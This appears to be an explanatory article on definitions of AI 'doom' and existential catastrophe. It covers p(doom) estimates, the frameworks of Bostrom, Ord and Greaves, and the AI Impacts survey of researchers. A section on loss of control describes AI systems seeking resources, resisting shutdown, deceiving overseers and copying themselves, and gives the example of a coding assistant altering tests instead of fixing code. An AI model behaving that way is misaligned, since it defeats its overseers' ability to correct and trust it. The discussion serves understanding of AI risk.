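# What "AI doom" means: definitions of existential catastrophe from AI, and how they differ from science fiction

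## The outcomes people call "AI doom"

"AI doom" is an informal name, with no agreed definition, for the worst outcomes that people fear from artificial intelligence. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, reports that some people mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. The term is also used for a disaster that kills a large part of the world's population. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%, as Axios reported in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). News coverage set his figure beside estimates of other outcomes. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), which described "doom" as a catch-all for several paths to catastrophe, also carried a remark by Anthropic's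 chief executive, Dario Amodei, that there is a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". The two estimates could easily reflect the same opinion, but nobody can tell without knowing how each man defines the outcome.

### Where "p(doom)" comes from, and what kind of number it is

People who estimate the probability of AI doom usually call their figure their "p(doom)". The programmer Tim Tyler seems to have been the first to write the term, in a 2009 comment on LessWrong, a web forum for people interested in rationality that later became a centre of discussion about AI risk. Tyler was writing about doomsday predictions in general, and wondered why people had so consistently overestimated p(doom). LessWrong users and AI researchers adopted the term for the risk from AI, and it became widely known in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and eminent scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and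 Yoshua Bengio began to warn the public.

A p(doom) is a subjective probability, one person's degree of belief that doom will happen, from 0 (it certainly won't) to 1 (it certainly will). It can't be calculated by counting events, as an airline's accident rate can, because nobody can count AI catastrophes. It must still follow the rules of probability. Someone who gives extinction a 10% chance must give human survival 90%, and must give at least 10% to any broader class of outcomes that includes extinction. The estimate should also guide what the person does, as a 10% chance of rain does.

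Estimates of the probability of doom have no track record. A weather forecaster earns trust when it rains on about a tenth of the days given a 10% chance, but no such test exists for the end of the world. Hinton, whose own figure is 10% to 20%, told CNN in August 2026 that anyone who offers one is making a wild guess, as Scribner notes. The AI scientist Yann LeCun also says that any guess is a wild one, but he still makes a probability judgement, without a number, when he says doom is a lot less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined the company's board in September 2026, published a set of estimates in 2023 and warned that he might say 33% on one day and 66% on another.

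Axios observed that in an AI lab, 10% can be a way of expressing enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while almost nobody would accept a 10% risk from a plane or a drug. That uncertainty affects how far the estimate should move when evidence comes in, but it doesn't make the estimated risk any smaller.

### The possible outcomes

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) describe a future by whether humans are biologically alive, whether they have enough civilisation left to keep going or rebuild, and whether they have any real influence over where the future is heading. If we also consider whether a loss is permanent, we can distinguish the outcomes called "doom" fairly clearly.

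| Outcome | Are humans alive? | What happens to civilisation? | Do humans have a say? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recoverable global catastrophe | Yes, though billions may die | It suffers badly; survivors can rebuild | Yes, or they can regain it |
| Irreversible collapse of civilisation | Yes, perhaps in small numbers | It falls, and survivors can never rebuild | Only over what little remains |
| AI takeover with survivors | Yes, some or all | It may carry on under AI control | No |
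| Permanent disempowerment without violence | Yes, and perhaps prosperous | It carries on | No, and they cannot get it back |
| Human extinction | No | No human civilisation remains | No |

A global catastrophe is a disaster that causes very large losses worldwide but from which humanity could recover. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, set the threshold at roughly 10% of the world's population, but they count people *affected*, and their examples include mass unemployment that destabilises whole economies. Counting only deaths would set a much stricter threshold. The 1918 influenza, another of their examples, killed 50 to 100 million people, which was probably no more than 6% of the world's population at the time.

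It is hard to establish that a collapse of civilisation would be irreversible. A collapse may last for centuries and still be recoverable, and recovery need not bring back today's institutions or machines. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that if survivors haven't rebuilt by some date, that doesn't prove they never could. Anyone who predicts an irreversible collapse therefore has to explain what would stop people from trying again. Grey and Segerie treat such a collapse as possible in principle but extremely unlikely.

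An AI takeover means that AI systems that do not share human aims gain effectively all power, whether they then kill everyone, kill most people, or let people live in comfort. Permanent disempowerment means that humans survive but permanently lose any real influence over their future. A takeover with survivors would usually cause this, but so might a long series of seemingly sensible decisions to let machines handle things, without any attack. Handing work to machines counts as permanent disempowerment only if people also lose the means to take it back.

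Extinction, meaning that no living humans remain, is the simplest of these outcomes to define and the hardest to bring about. A catastrophe that killed 99% of humanity would leave about 80 million people, and anyone who argues that AI will cause extinction has to explain how those survivors would die too. People live far apart and in very different conditions, and many could survive the loss of modern institutions.

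Writers on the subject often use the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term "existential catastrophe", which means the destruction, or the permanent and drastic reduction, of humanity's long-term potential, whether or not anyone dies. The term covers extinction, irreversible collapse, permanent disempowerment and any takeover that people could never undo. It excludes catastrophes from which humanity could recover, however many people they kill. "Existential risk", or x-risk, is the risk of an existential catastrophe, though many people use it to mean only the risk of extinction.

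Sienicki and Sienicki rightly reject reading the table as a ranking in which each row is worse than the one above. Measured by deaths, an engineered pandemic that kills four billion people is far worse than a future in which nobody dies, everyone is well fed, and no human ever again decides anything that matters. But if the pandemic's survivors rebuild within two centuries, only the second outcome is permanent.

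Which outcome is worse overall depends on one's moral view. Barnard's *Taboo P(doom)* describes an extreme case in which humanity misses out on 99.99% of the value its future could have held, but everyone who is born lives a very good life. A total utilitarian, who adds up the wellbeing of everyone who will ever exist, must count that as a loss almost as large as extinction. Someone who thinks that failing to create a happy person harms no one will find it tolerable, and will care far more about preventing the pandemic. An estimate that combines the two outcomes is of little use to either person.

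A person's p(doom) also depends on which outcome counts as doom, even when all the estimates are made on the same day. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* sets out the estimates Christiano gave in 2023. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%. He put the chance that most humans die within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete at 20% (11% because of a takeover and 9% for other reasons, such as more destructive war or terrorism). He put the chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future in that period at 46%. This last figure includes the 22% for takeover and the 9% for deaths without one, which leaves 15% for futures that go permanently wrong in some other way. None of these outcomes requires every human to die.

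### People misusing AI, and people losing control of it

Scribner divides the feared causes into two kinds. In the first, people use powerful AI as a weapon. The system may work exactly as its makers designed it, and the harm comes from the person giving the instructions. Grey and Segerie explain that designing a new pathogen or disabling a country's infrastructure has until now taken a team of experts and a lot of money, but with AI a single determined person might manage it.

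Loss of control is the less familiar cause. It usually starts with a misaligned AI system, one that pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. Developers cannot write down everything they want, so they train the system on something they can measure, and it may learn to satisfy that measure instead of doing what they want. A coding assistant that learns to alter the tests rather than fix the program is misaligned, though in a weak system this is only a nuisance.

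The argument for a worse outcome starts from the premise that money, computing power and freedom from interruption are useful for almost any aim. A system that plans well enough may therefore try to acquire resources and avoid being switched off, because it could not finish its task otherwise. If it can also deceive its overseers and copy itself to other machines, people may be unable to stop it. The argument does not assume that the system hates people or is conscious. Sienicki and Sienicki accept the argument only in a conditional form. In their view, a system's behavior depends on how it works and on the constraints around it, so it does not follow that every capable AI must seek power.

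Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, so people could not expect to out-plan it or check its work. The route to it that researchers fear most is one where AI systems improve AI faster than humans can understand or contain the process. If the resulting system is misaligned, a takeover becomes a serious possibility.

Some dangers fit neither description well. Grey and Segerie classify systemic risks separately. In these, nobody intends harm and no single AI system has to misbehave, but most of humanity loses its influence because people become too dependent on AI or too few people hold power. Permanent disempowerment without violence would most likely happen this way. People would have lost control in the everyday sense, but testing any one system for misalignment might reveal no problem.

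The cause doesn't determine the outcome either. A terrorist using an obedient AI could start a pandemic, and so could a misaligned AI acting alone. A dictator whose AI systems did everything he asked might set up a regime that nobody could ever remove, which Grey and Segerie count as an existential catastrophe even though no AI escaped human control. Prevention, however, depends heavily on the cause. Checking who may use a model is a sensible precaution against terrorists, but it doesn't help if the model itself is misaligned.

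### Four questions to put to an estimate

Anyone who hears a p(doom) estimate can ask which outcome it refers to, by when, from what cause, and under what conditions. In *Stop talking about p(doom)*, King (2024) argues that the term is so ambiguous that people worried about AI should stop using it. Most of the ambiguities he lists arise because one of these questions is left unanswered.

A commenter on King's essay invented a conversation that shows how people can misunderstand each other when they give a p(doom) without saying which outcome they mean. Alice says her p(doom) is 90%, meaning disempowerment. Bob thinks she means extinction, can't see why AI systems would kill everybody, and says his own is 5%. Alice wrongly concludes that Bob thinks disempowerment is unlikely. He thinks it is 95% likely, but accepts it for the sake of progress. They never discover that they nearly agree on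 how likely disempowerment is and disagree about whether it would be acceptable.

The time frame can change a figure just as much. King has seen people use the same term for death within five to ten years and for death within 80 to 200. He notes that the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently means death at any time in the indefinite future. A steady risk of 1% a year adds up to a little under 10% over a decade and about 63% over a century, so two people who agree on the annual risk can report figures that differ by more than a factor of six.

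Some people may count only catastrophes caused by misaligned AI, while others may add those caused by deliberate misuse of AI. King reports that many people also include nuclear war and climate change, whether or not AI contributes to them.

The condition is the easiest part to overlook. A conditional probability is the chance of one thing given that another has happened, and many estimates of doom silently assume that somebody builds superintelligence. Leaving other causes aside, the arithmetic is

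p(doom) = p(superintelligence) × p(doom, given superintelligence).

Suppose one person thinks there is a 20% chance of superintelligence within ten years and a 50% chance that it would then kill everyone. A second is certain that superintelligence will arrive within ten years but thinks there is a 10% chance that it would kill everyone. Both have a p(doom) of 10%, even though the first thinks superintelligence would be five times as likely to kill everyone if it arrived. News of a breakthrough in AI capabilities should alarm the first person but not the second, who already expected superintelligence.

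Estimates of the danger also depend on what people do about it. Christiano's 22% for takeover included 15% for a takeover by AI systems that humans build, rather than by later systems that AI builds. For the 15%, he assumed that people would make realistic efforts to prevent such a takeover. He said he would put it nearer 50% if they made no effort at all.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the most pessimistic writers on AI, makes this his first complaint about the term. *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* reproduces his remarks. He asks for estimates that depend on a stated course of action, warns that people with equal numbers may have "wildly different models", and compares the social role of p(doom) to that of an astrological sign. He would rather ask people what minimum policy they think would prevent extinction. Readers replied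 that this is no clearer, since he does not say whose policy he means or how small a remaining risk would count as prevention. One defended asking for the probability of AI takeover, as a reasonable question about a definite event. That also seems the better answer to King, whose complaint about ambiguity applies to a bare p(doom) but hardly to an estimate that names its outcome, date, cause and condition. Yudkowsky's point about equal numbers still holds, because even a well-defined figure shows little of the reasoning behind it.

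Someone can also answer several of the questions without giving a number. According to Axios, Christiano wrote in September 2026 that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and that "most people could die" if that happens. He names a condition, a cause and two separate outcomes, and leaves out only the date, whereas Amodei's 25% specifies very little beyond the probability.

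## Bostrom and Ord: catastrophe as the loss of humanity's potential

Two decades before p(doom) became a familiar term, Nick Bostrom tried to define what the worst outcomes have in common. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) began by sorting risks by how many people they threaten and how badly. Some are endurable, such as a stolen car for one person, a recession for a country, or the thinning of the ozone layer for all of humanity. Others are, in his word, "terminal", such as a fatal crash for one person or genocide for a people. He called risks that are both global and terminal existential risks.

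An outcome can be terminal without killing anyone. Bostrom's examples for a single person include a life sentence and severe, permanent brain damage, because either can prevent the person from ever living the sort of life they aspire to. He applied the same idea to humanity, defining an existential risk as one that could destroy intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A conventional world war or a decade-long Nazi-style Reich wouldn't qualify, because humanity could eventually recover. Bostrom added that he did not mean to call such events acceptable.

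Bostrom divided existential risks into four classes. In a "bang", intelligent life from Earth dies out in a fairly sudden disaster, accidental or deliberate. In a "crunch", human life continues but can never develop into "posthumanity", a condition in which technology has given people capacities far beyond those of present humans. His example is a stable world government that stops technological progress, as in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. In a "shriek", some form of posthumanity arrives, but it is a very narrow part of what was possible and desirable. In a "whimper", a posthuman civilisation gradually and irrevocably loses the things we value, perhaps because competition favours those who devote all their resources to spreading.

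AI appears in two of the four classes, bangs and shrieks. In the bang, someone asks a badly programmed superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. In the shriek, a superintelligence takes over and carries out faulty goals, but doesn't necessarily kill everyone. Bostrom thought a small group that controlled the first superintelligence could also produce a shriek by having it impose their peculiar values on the world. So from the start, his concept included AI takeover with survivors and human tyranny through obedient AI.

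Bostrom conceded that nobody can tell which futures count as shrieks without knowing what is desirable, and he left that problem unsolved. For example, if it matters a great deal that people alive today live to become posthuman, then even a smooth transition eighty years from now would be an existential disaster, because almost all of them would be dead by then.

### The 2013 restatement and Ord's shorter version

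Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, kept the two-part definition but qualified both parts. The extinction must now be "premature", and the alternative is "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". He also replaced the four classes with new ones based on "technological maturity", meaning capabilities that bring economic productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. Humanity may die out before it reaches maturity. It may survive but never reach maturity, because civilisation collapses for good, levels off, or collapses and recovers in an endless cycle. It may reach maturity in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed", achieving only a small part of the value it could have. Or it may reach maturity with good prospects and later ruin them.

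Bostrom's argument for treating the loss of humanity's potential as far worse than a disaster that kills billions draws on the philosopher Derek Parfit. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only extinction ends the rest of history. Most people think the reverse. Bostrom estimated how many future lives are at stake. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time, there is room for about 10^16 lives of a hundred years each. Cutting the risk of losing them by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth a hundred million lives in expectation. From this he drew a rule of thumb he called "maxipok", which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning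 any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe.

Bostrom used "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life rather than the species Homo sapiens. He imagined a future in which machine intelligence without any conscious experience replaces biological intelligence. That world would be rich and capable, but arguably nobody would be there to enjoy it. Given his definition, he therefore classed it as flawed realisation, a case of mature technology put to no good use, rather than as human extinction, even though it might contain no biological humans.

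In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord, a philosopher then at Oxford, shortened the definition for a general audience. He defines existential risks as those that "threaten the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Extinction would destroy that potential, as would an irreversible collapse of civilisation or a dystopia in which civilisation stays intact but is "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value". He explicitly excludes new dark ages, terrible though they would be.

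The classes line up roughly as follows.

| What happens | Bostrom, 2002 | Bostrom, 2013 | Ord, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent life from Earth dies out early | Bang | Human extinction | Extinction |
| Humanity survives but stays far below what it could reach | Crunch | Permanent stagnation | Unrecoverable collapse, or a locked-in dystopia |
| Advanced technology arrives and people or machines put it to poor use for good | Shriek | Flawed realisation | Unrecoverable dystopia |
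| A good start decays | Whimper | Flawed realisation or subsequent ruination | No class of its own |

Some outcomes that Ord counts as existential catastrophes would not look like catastrophes to the people living through them. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes passages in which he argues that locking in the present state of civilisation would count, if our potential greatly exceeds it. He compares this to parents who choose not to educate their child. The child isn't suffering, but the long-term result may be catastrophic. He also holds that a catastrophe occurs at the point of no return, which may come long before the harm. On this view, a gradual loss of human control over AI, with no attack and no obvious turning point, can be an existential catastrophe.

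### Greaves tests the definitions

These definitions depend on the word "potential", which neither philosopher defined precisely. Hilary Greaves, also a philosopher at Oxford, tried to be more precise in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023) by testing a series of definitions against difficult cases.

Greaves starts with the definition most people would guess, that an existential catastrophe is the extinction of the human species. This definition has two faults. First, extinction is a catastrophe only if it comes early, since humanity will die out someday whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will eventually run out of usable energy. Second, the definition refers to a species. If our descendants evolved so far that biologists gave them a new name, Homo sapiens would be gone, but that alone would be no cause for concern. Greaves thinks the same could be true of successors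 that people build, including AI, if they have the qualities that make human extinction such a loss, which she takes to be intelligence and a high degree of sentience, meaning the capacity for wellbeing.

That leads her to "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". She writes "Earth-originating" because people who had moved to other planets would not be extinct, and because aliens would not make up for our loss. She considers this the best definition based on extinction, but too narrow, because it leaves out a nuclear war whose survivors never rise above subsistence and a permanent world dictatorship under which most people live badly.

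*Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) describes a hypothetical totalitarian regime that nobody can overthrow. It rules for thousands of years, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture and everyone dies. If only extinction counted, the existential catastrophe would be the volcano, even though humanity had already lost most of its potential once the regime was secure.

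Greaves therefore considers a definition based on value, in which an existential catastrophe is any event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. She measures that value by what would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. This version depends on how things actually turn out, so people living under a dictatorship could never be sure that its rise had been an existential catastrophe, because it might yet fall.

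More strangely, the definition can count a good deed as an existential catastrophe. Suppose you help a stranger across the road. The small delay changes which children are later born, and a century later this leads to a permanent totalitarian takeover. Greaves finds this implication only "arguably a little strange" and doesn't treat it as a refutation. Nobody would have had reason to prevent the good deed, since refusing to help was just as likely to end in disaster. Requiring a catastrophe's harm to occur within the event itself, as a tsunami's deaths do, wouldn't fix the definition. Most of the badness of extinction lies in the empty ages that follow it, so this rule would exclude extinction, the clearest case of an existential catastrophe.

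A better solution is to use *expected* value, the average value of the possible futures, weighted by probability. Helping someone across the road doesn't change that average in any way that anyone could have foreseen. Cotton-Barratt and Ord had proposed this approach in 2015 to handle the case of a dictatorship from which humanity has a slight chance of escaping. Under Bostrom's wording, the takeover is hardly an existential catastrophe if humanity later escapes, because the loss of potential was not permanent. Under theirs, it is an existential catastrophe when it happens, because most of the expected value is lost then. A later escape is a separate and enormous gain, which they named an "existential eucatastrophe", using the Greek prefix "eu-", meaning "good".

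In simplified form, Greaves's test is

E(before) − E(after) > α × [E(before) − E(extinction)].

Here E(before) is the expected value of the future without the event, E(after) is that value given the event, and E(extinction) is what would remain if humanity died out immediately and painlessly. The fraction α is how much must be lost for the event to count as an existential catastrophe. Greaves suggests that either 50% or 90% would be reasonable.

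The phrase "given the event" still needs a precise meaning. Greaves describes a dictatorship that has secretly used AI to make itself permanent, while its subjects still hope to overthrow it. Suppose they think there is a 10% chance that it is permanent, and then they discover the truth. Their probability jumps to nearly 100%, and the expected value of the future, as they estimate it, collapses. But finding out about a catastrophe is surely not itself a catastrophe. Greaves's solution is to count only what an event causes and ignore what it reveals. If people had come across such evidence, the regime would have been exactly as permanent as it already was, so the probability stays at 10% and the discovery does not count as a catastrophe. Philosophers call this way of revising probabilities "counterfactual imaging". She also considers using objective chances, which don't depend on what anyone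 knows, but finds it hard to say which science should supply them.

Greaves then returns to "potential" and considers three possible meanings. The first is the value of the best future that is still possible. Almost nothing becomes strictly impossible, so on this reading a dictatorship with a 1% chance of being overthrown would leave humanity's potential untouched, even though it destroyed 99% of what anyone could reasonably hope for. The second is the value to expect if humanity acts as well as it can. This reading excludes dictatorships that the concept should include, since they are disasters precisely because people do not act well. The third is expected value. Greaves concludes that, when "potential" is properly understood, defining catastrophe by lost potential is the same as defining it by lost expected value, and that "expected value" is the less confusing term.

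Finally, she adds permanence to her preferred definition, so that an event must permanently destroy a large fraction of humanity's expected value. Without this condition, the definition could include a case where a sadist creates so many tortured people this century that their suffering outweighs everything from 2200 onwards, after which life returns to normal. That could destroy as much expected value as extinction, but nobody who worries about existential risk has such a case in mind.

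### Three futures with made-up values

A hypothetical example shows how much this definition differs from a count of deaths. Suppose the future currently has an expected value of 100, and immediate, painless extinction with no successors of any kind has a value of 0. Suppose also that value adds up across all the lives ever lived, and that most of those lives would be far from Earth.

In one future, AI kills everyone and leaves nothing of value behind, so 0 remains. In another, 90% of people die and civilisation recovers. More than seven billion deaths and several centuries of rebuilding are a terrible loss, but a small one compared with the millions of years of history that follow, so we might say 98 remains. In the third, nobody dies and people live well throughout the solar system, but AI permanently takes the rest of the reachable universe and does nothing worthwhile with it. The solar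 system is such a small part of what humanity could have had that even a score of 1 overstates what remains.

| Future | Value left | Human extinction? | Global catastrophe (10% or more die)? | Existential catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies | 0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 90% die and civilisation recovers | 98 | No | Yes | No |
| People live well in the solar system, AI takes the rest | 1 | No | No | Yes |

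With α at 90%, an event must destroy more than 90 of the 100 units to count as an existential catastrophe. The recovery future loses 2 and the solar-system future loses 99, so only the solar-system future qualifies, even though nobody dies in it and billions die in the recovery future. Someone who thinks AI will very likely take most of the universe and leave people in peace can therefore estimate existential risk as very high and still have a low p(doom), if by doom they mean death.

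The scores assume that whatever AI does with the universe is worthless. If AI systems killed everyone but then filled the universe with happy, intelligent beings, and this were worth 80, only 20 units would be lost, which is less than α even if α is set at 50%. This illustrates Greaves's point that human extinction need not be an existential catastrophe if something worthwhile follows. She adds that the successors need not be sentient themselves, provided that they create large numbers of sentient beings whose lives go well. Émile Torres, a philosopher who has since become a fierce critic of the concept, raised a similar puzzle, the "Problem of Good Extinction", in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, written for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. If a species better than ours gradually evolved from us, Homo sapiens would be extinct, but the result would look desirable.

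Ord takes a similar view. In passages reproduced in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity*, he explains that he speaks of humanity because humans are the only beings we know of who respond to moral reasons, and that any new moral agents we give rise to should count as humanity too. But one of his examples of a dystopia that people might choose is a world in which we replace ourselves with machines incapable of feeling. So for all these philosophers, whether our replacement by an AI is an existential catastrophe depends on what the AI is like and what it does. Killing eight billion people would still be wrong even if the outcome didn't meet their definitions of existential catastrophe.

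### The trouble with the word "existential"

Most people who hear "existential risk" think of a threat to our existence. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) complain that the media repeatedly report Ord's one-in-six estimate for existential catastrophe as a one-in-six chance of extinction. Specialists also misuse the term. Convergence Analysis quotes two researchers who gave a certain kind of pandemic a one-in-ten-thousand chance of "causing an existential risk", which literally means a chance of causing a chance of catastrophe.

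Greaves has some sympathy with the complaint, but thinks it shows only that the concept needs a different name. The concept would still need a definition. She also suggests that the word can be defended, because the existence of a flourishing future is at stake. This defence is ingenious, but it won't help newspaper readers. Cotton-Barratt and Ord more practically suggest using the term "extinction risk" whenever that is what one means. This would have prevented some of the confusion, but it doesn't give people a plain name for the solar-system future, so they go on calling it "existential" or "doom".

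### How drastic is "drastic"?

Cremer and Kemp also argue that the definitions are too vague for serious risk assessment. The definitions don't specify how much potential must be lost, or how likely it must be that the loss is permanent. Two analysts can therefore agree on every fact about a possible future and still disagree about whether it is an existential catastrophe.

Defining catastrophe as lost expected value answers the question about permanence fairly well. A 1% chance of escaping a dictatorship then leaves about 1% of the value, so nobody has to decide how permanent the loss must be. The question about size is harder. Ord deliberately leaves the threshold vague, but says that most of our potential must be gone, with "very little" left. Convergence Analysis would rather write "the vast majority" into the definition. Greaves thinks α should be vague because the concept itself is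 vague.

How much this matters depends on whether many likely futures fall near the line. Suppose that AI takes 70% of the reachable universe and humanity keeps 30%. If value is proportional to territory, that is an existential catastrophe with α at 50% but not with α at 90%. If such in-between futures are rare, the threshold can stay vague without doing harm. *Beyond existential risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) argues that they are not rare. It rejects an assumption it finds in Bostrom's maxipok rule, that most futures are either close to the best possible or close to worthless. MacAskill and Assadi argue that people could greatly improve the long-term future by influencing which values and institutions become locked in, even where no existential catastrophe is at stake. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's version of their summary, *Against Maxipok*, defended a weaker form of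 the assumption. The commenter thought that most things that could lock in and take us away from the best outcomes would leave less than a tenth of the value. If that is right, most verdicts will be the same for any α from 50% to 90%. But it is a guess about the distant future, and the definition provides no evidence for it.

### Whose values?

The most serious objection is that the definition takes sides in moral philosophy. Cremer and Kemp trace the definition to three beliefs. The first is transhumanism, the view that it would be good for people to develop into something beyond human. The others are total utilitarianism and strong longtermism, the view that in some situations we should choose whatever we expect to be best for the far future. They call the combination the "techno-utopian approach" and think few people accept it. In a survey they cite, under a quarter of philosophers favoured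 consequentialism, the family of theories that includes total utilitarianism.

Their best example is a future in which people live sustainably and fairly for the next billion years without major technological progress. Bostrom's 2013 classification counts this as permanent stagnation, and therefore as an existential catastrophe, like extinction in a nuclear war. Torres makes a similar charge about the concept's history, telling the writer R.U. Sirius in *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?* that it was "tightly bound up with transhumanism from the start". The 2002 paper largely supports this. Its formal definition does not mention posthumanity, but its descriptions of crunches, shrieks and whimpers all do.

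We can score the three futures again for somebody who cares only about people alive today, with 100 now standing for all of them living out good lives. If everyone dies, the score is 0. If 90% die, it is at most 10, however well civilisation recovers afterwards. If AI takes the distant universe and leaves people in comfort, it is still 100. Under a definition that leaves "value" open, this reverses the results for the last two futures. The disaster that kills billions is now an existential catastrophe, at least with α at 50%, and the loss of the distant universe is not.

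Bostrom replies that with mature technology, people might live for as long as their physical resources allowed, perhaps as software. Somebody who cared only about people alive today would then have a strong interest in the resources of the rest of the universe. The reply works only if people alive today survive long enough to benefit and would want such a life.

Bostrom acknowledged in 2013 that the concept is "in part an evaluative notion", but he thinks that people with very different moral views have reason to prevent existential catastrophes. The philosopher Robert Adams, for example, sees humanity's future as a vast shared project to which we owe some loyalty. Others may feel a duty to pass on what their ancestors left them, or believe that God would object to our destroying his creation. Bostrom adds that if we are unsure what is valuable, we should keep our options open, which means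 surviving with our powers and judgement intact.

Cremer and Kemp accept much of this for extinction, but argue that such reasons don't cover everything else in the definition. They seem to be right about that. A person can feel bound to hand civilisation on to their grandchildren without thinking it a catastrophe if those grandchildren never leave the solar system. Bostrom's case for including stagnation rests on a value judgement, although he says that the criteria for extinction and stagnation, unlike those for his other two classes, are purely descriptive. He includes stagnation because mature technology could produce astronomical numbers of long and fulfilling lives, and he regards their absence as an enormous loss.

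Another reply is to leave "value" undefined. Cotton-Barratt and Ord say that it refers to "whatever it is we care about". Ord also hopes that humanity will first make itself safe and then work out what its potential is, in a "Long Reflection". Cremer and Kemp object that people can't protect their potential before they know what it is. They also think that leaving the term undefined tends to hide the author's values, although it was meant to remove them, and that Bostrom's values are easier to argue with because he states them openly. Greaves doubts that a purely descriptive definition would be an improvement, and notes that nobody has yet produced one that covers more than extinction.

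The disagreement has practical implications for AI. Ord gives "an irrevocable relinquishment of further technology progress" as an example of an existential catastrophe. A permanent ban on advanced AI might therefore also be an existential catastrophe if it kept humanity from ever developing much further. Cremer and Kemp observe that Ord ranks AI as the largest existential risk of the next hundred years but recommends research into safe versions of it, where they would have considered slowing or stopping. The definition gives no reason to oppose a long delay, however, since Bostrom regards even several million years as "brief" when the whole future is at stake.

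Cremer and Kemp propose that scientists study how likely a catastrophe is to kill a great many people, or everyone, while philosophers and the public separately debate which kinds of society would be worth having or avoiding. This division is plainly workable for extinction, since people who disagree about population ethics can still agree on whether anyone is alive. It is harder to see how it would work for the solar-system future. Scientists could estimate how likely AI is to take the rest of the universe, but nobody could say whether anything had gone wrong without judging what people ought to have had.

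## The survey question put to thousands of AI researchers

The best-known survey of AI researchers combines extinction and permanent disempowerment in a single question, whereas Cremer and Kemp would separate them. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2024 results don't seem to be out yet. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, promised them "soon" in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, but *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, November 2026) still used the 2023 answers for comparison.

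Those answers are three years old, and opinion may have changed since. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In 2023, AI Impacts asked a different question, about what pace of progress would make respondents most optimistic, and 35% chose a slower one.

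*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, published in a journal in October 2025, reports the 2023 round of the survey. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues wrote to about 20,000 people with papers at six leading AI venues, offered each $50, and received 2,778 responses, from 15% of the working addresses. They asked how likely it is that future progress in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

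### What the phrase joins together

The phrase covers both extinction and futures in which people survive but permanently lose their power, with or without an attack. It leaves out a disaster that kills half of humanity if the survivors recover. AI Impacts chose the broad wording to include any scenario that is "effectively the end of humanity", even if some people are still alive.

Other cases depend on how a respondent reads the question. "Similarly" could mean that the disempowerment must be as permanent as extinction, or that it must also be about as bad. A future in which people live comfortably under AI rule might count on the first reading but not on the second. If civilisation collapses for good and the survivors farm in scattered villages, they still run their own lives, so it isn't obvious that humanity has been disempowered. A dictator with obedient AI systems disempowers almost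 everybody, but a human is still in charge. The survey's wording comes close to Bostrom's "existential catastrophe" without mentioning potential, and respondents have a few seconds to decide what it covers.

### Four ways of asking

Grace and her colleagues wrote three versions of the question and gave each respondent one at random. One asked about catastrophe caused by any future advances in AI, another about catastrophe caused by human inability to control advanced AI, and the third about catastrophe caused by advances in AI within the next 100 years. All three used the same phrase about extinction and disempowerment.

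Everyone also answered an older question about the long-run impact on humanity of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task, without help, better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents were told to assume that such machines will exist at some point. They then divided 100% probability among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

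| What researchers estimated in 2023 | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or similar disempowerment, any AI cause | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, because humans can't control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| The same, any AI cause, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| "Extremely bad" impact, if high-level machine intelligence exists | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

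The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high answers. Kauk calculates that the middle 90% of answers to the any-cause version ran from 0% to 70%. Reporting a single figure for what AI researchers think therefore leaves out how widely they disagree.

The answers to the three versions differ only slightly, but one difference is in the wrong direction. A catastrophe that happens because humans can't control AI is also a catastrophe caused by advances in AI, so it can't be the more likely of the two. Yet people asked about loss of control gave higher answers on every measure than people asked about advances in AI. Each person saw only one version, so no individual contradicted themselves. But random assignment should have produced groups with similar opinions, and the 3.2-point gap between the means is about 2.7 times its standard error, which is more than chance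 would usually produce. The 2022 round had the same pattern, with means of 20.5% for loss of control and 15.7% for advances in AI, though from far fewer answers.

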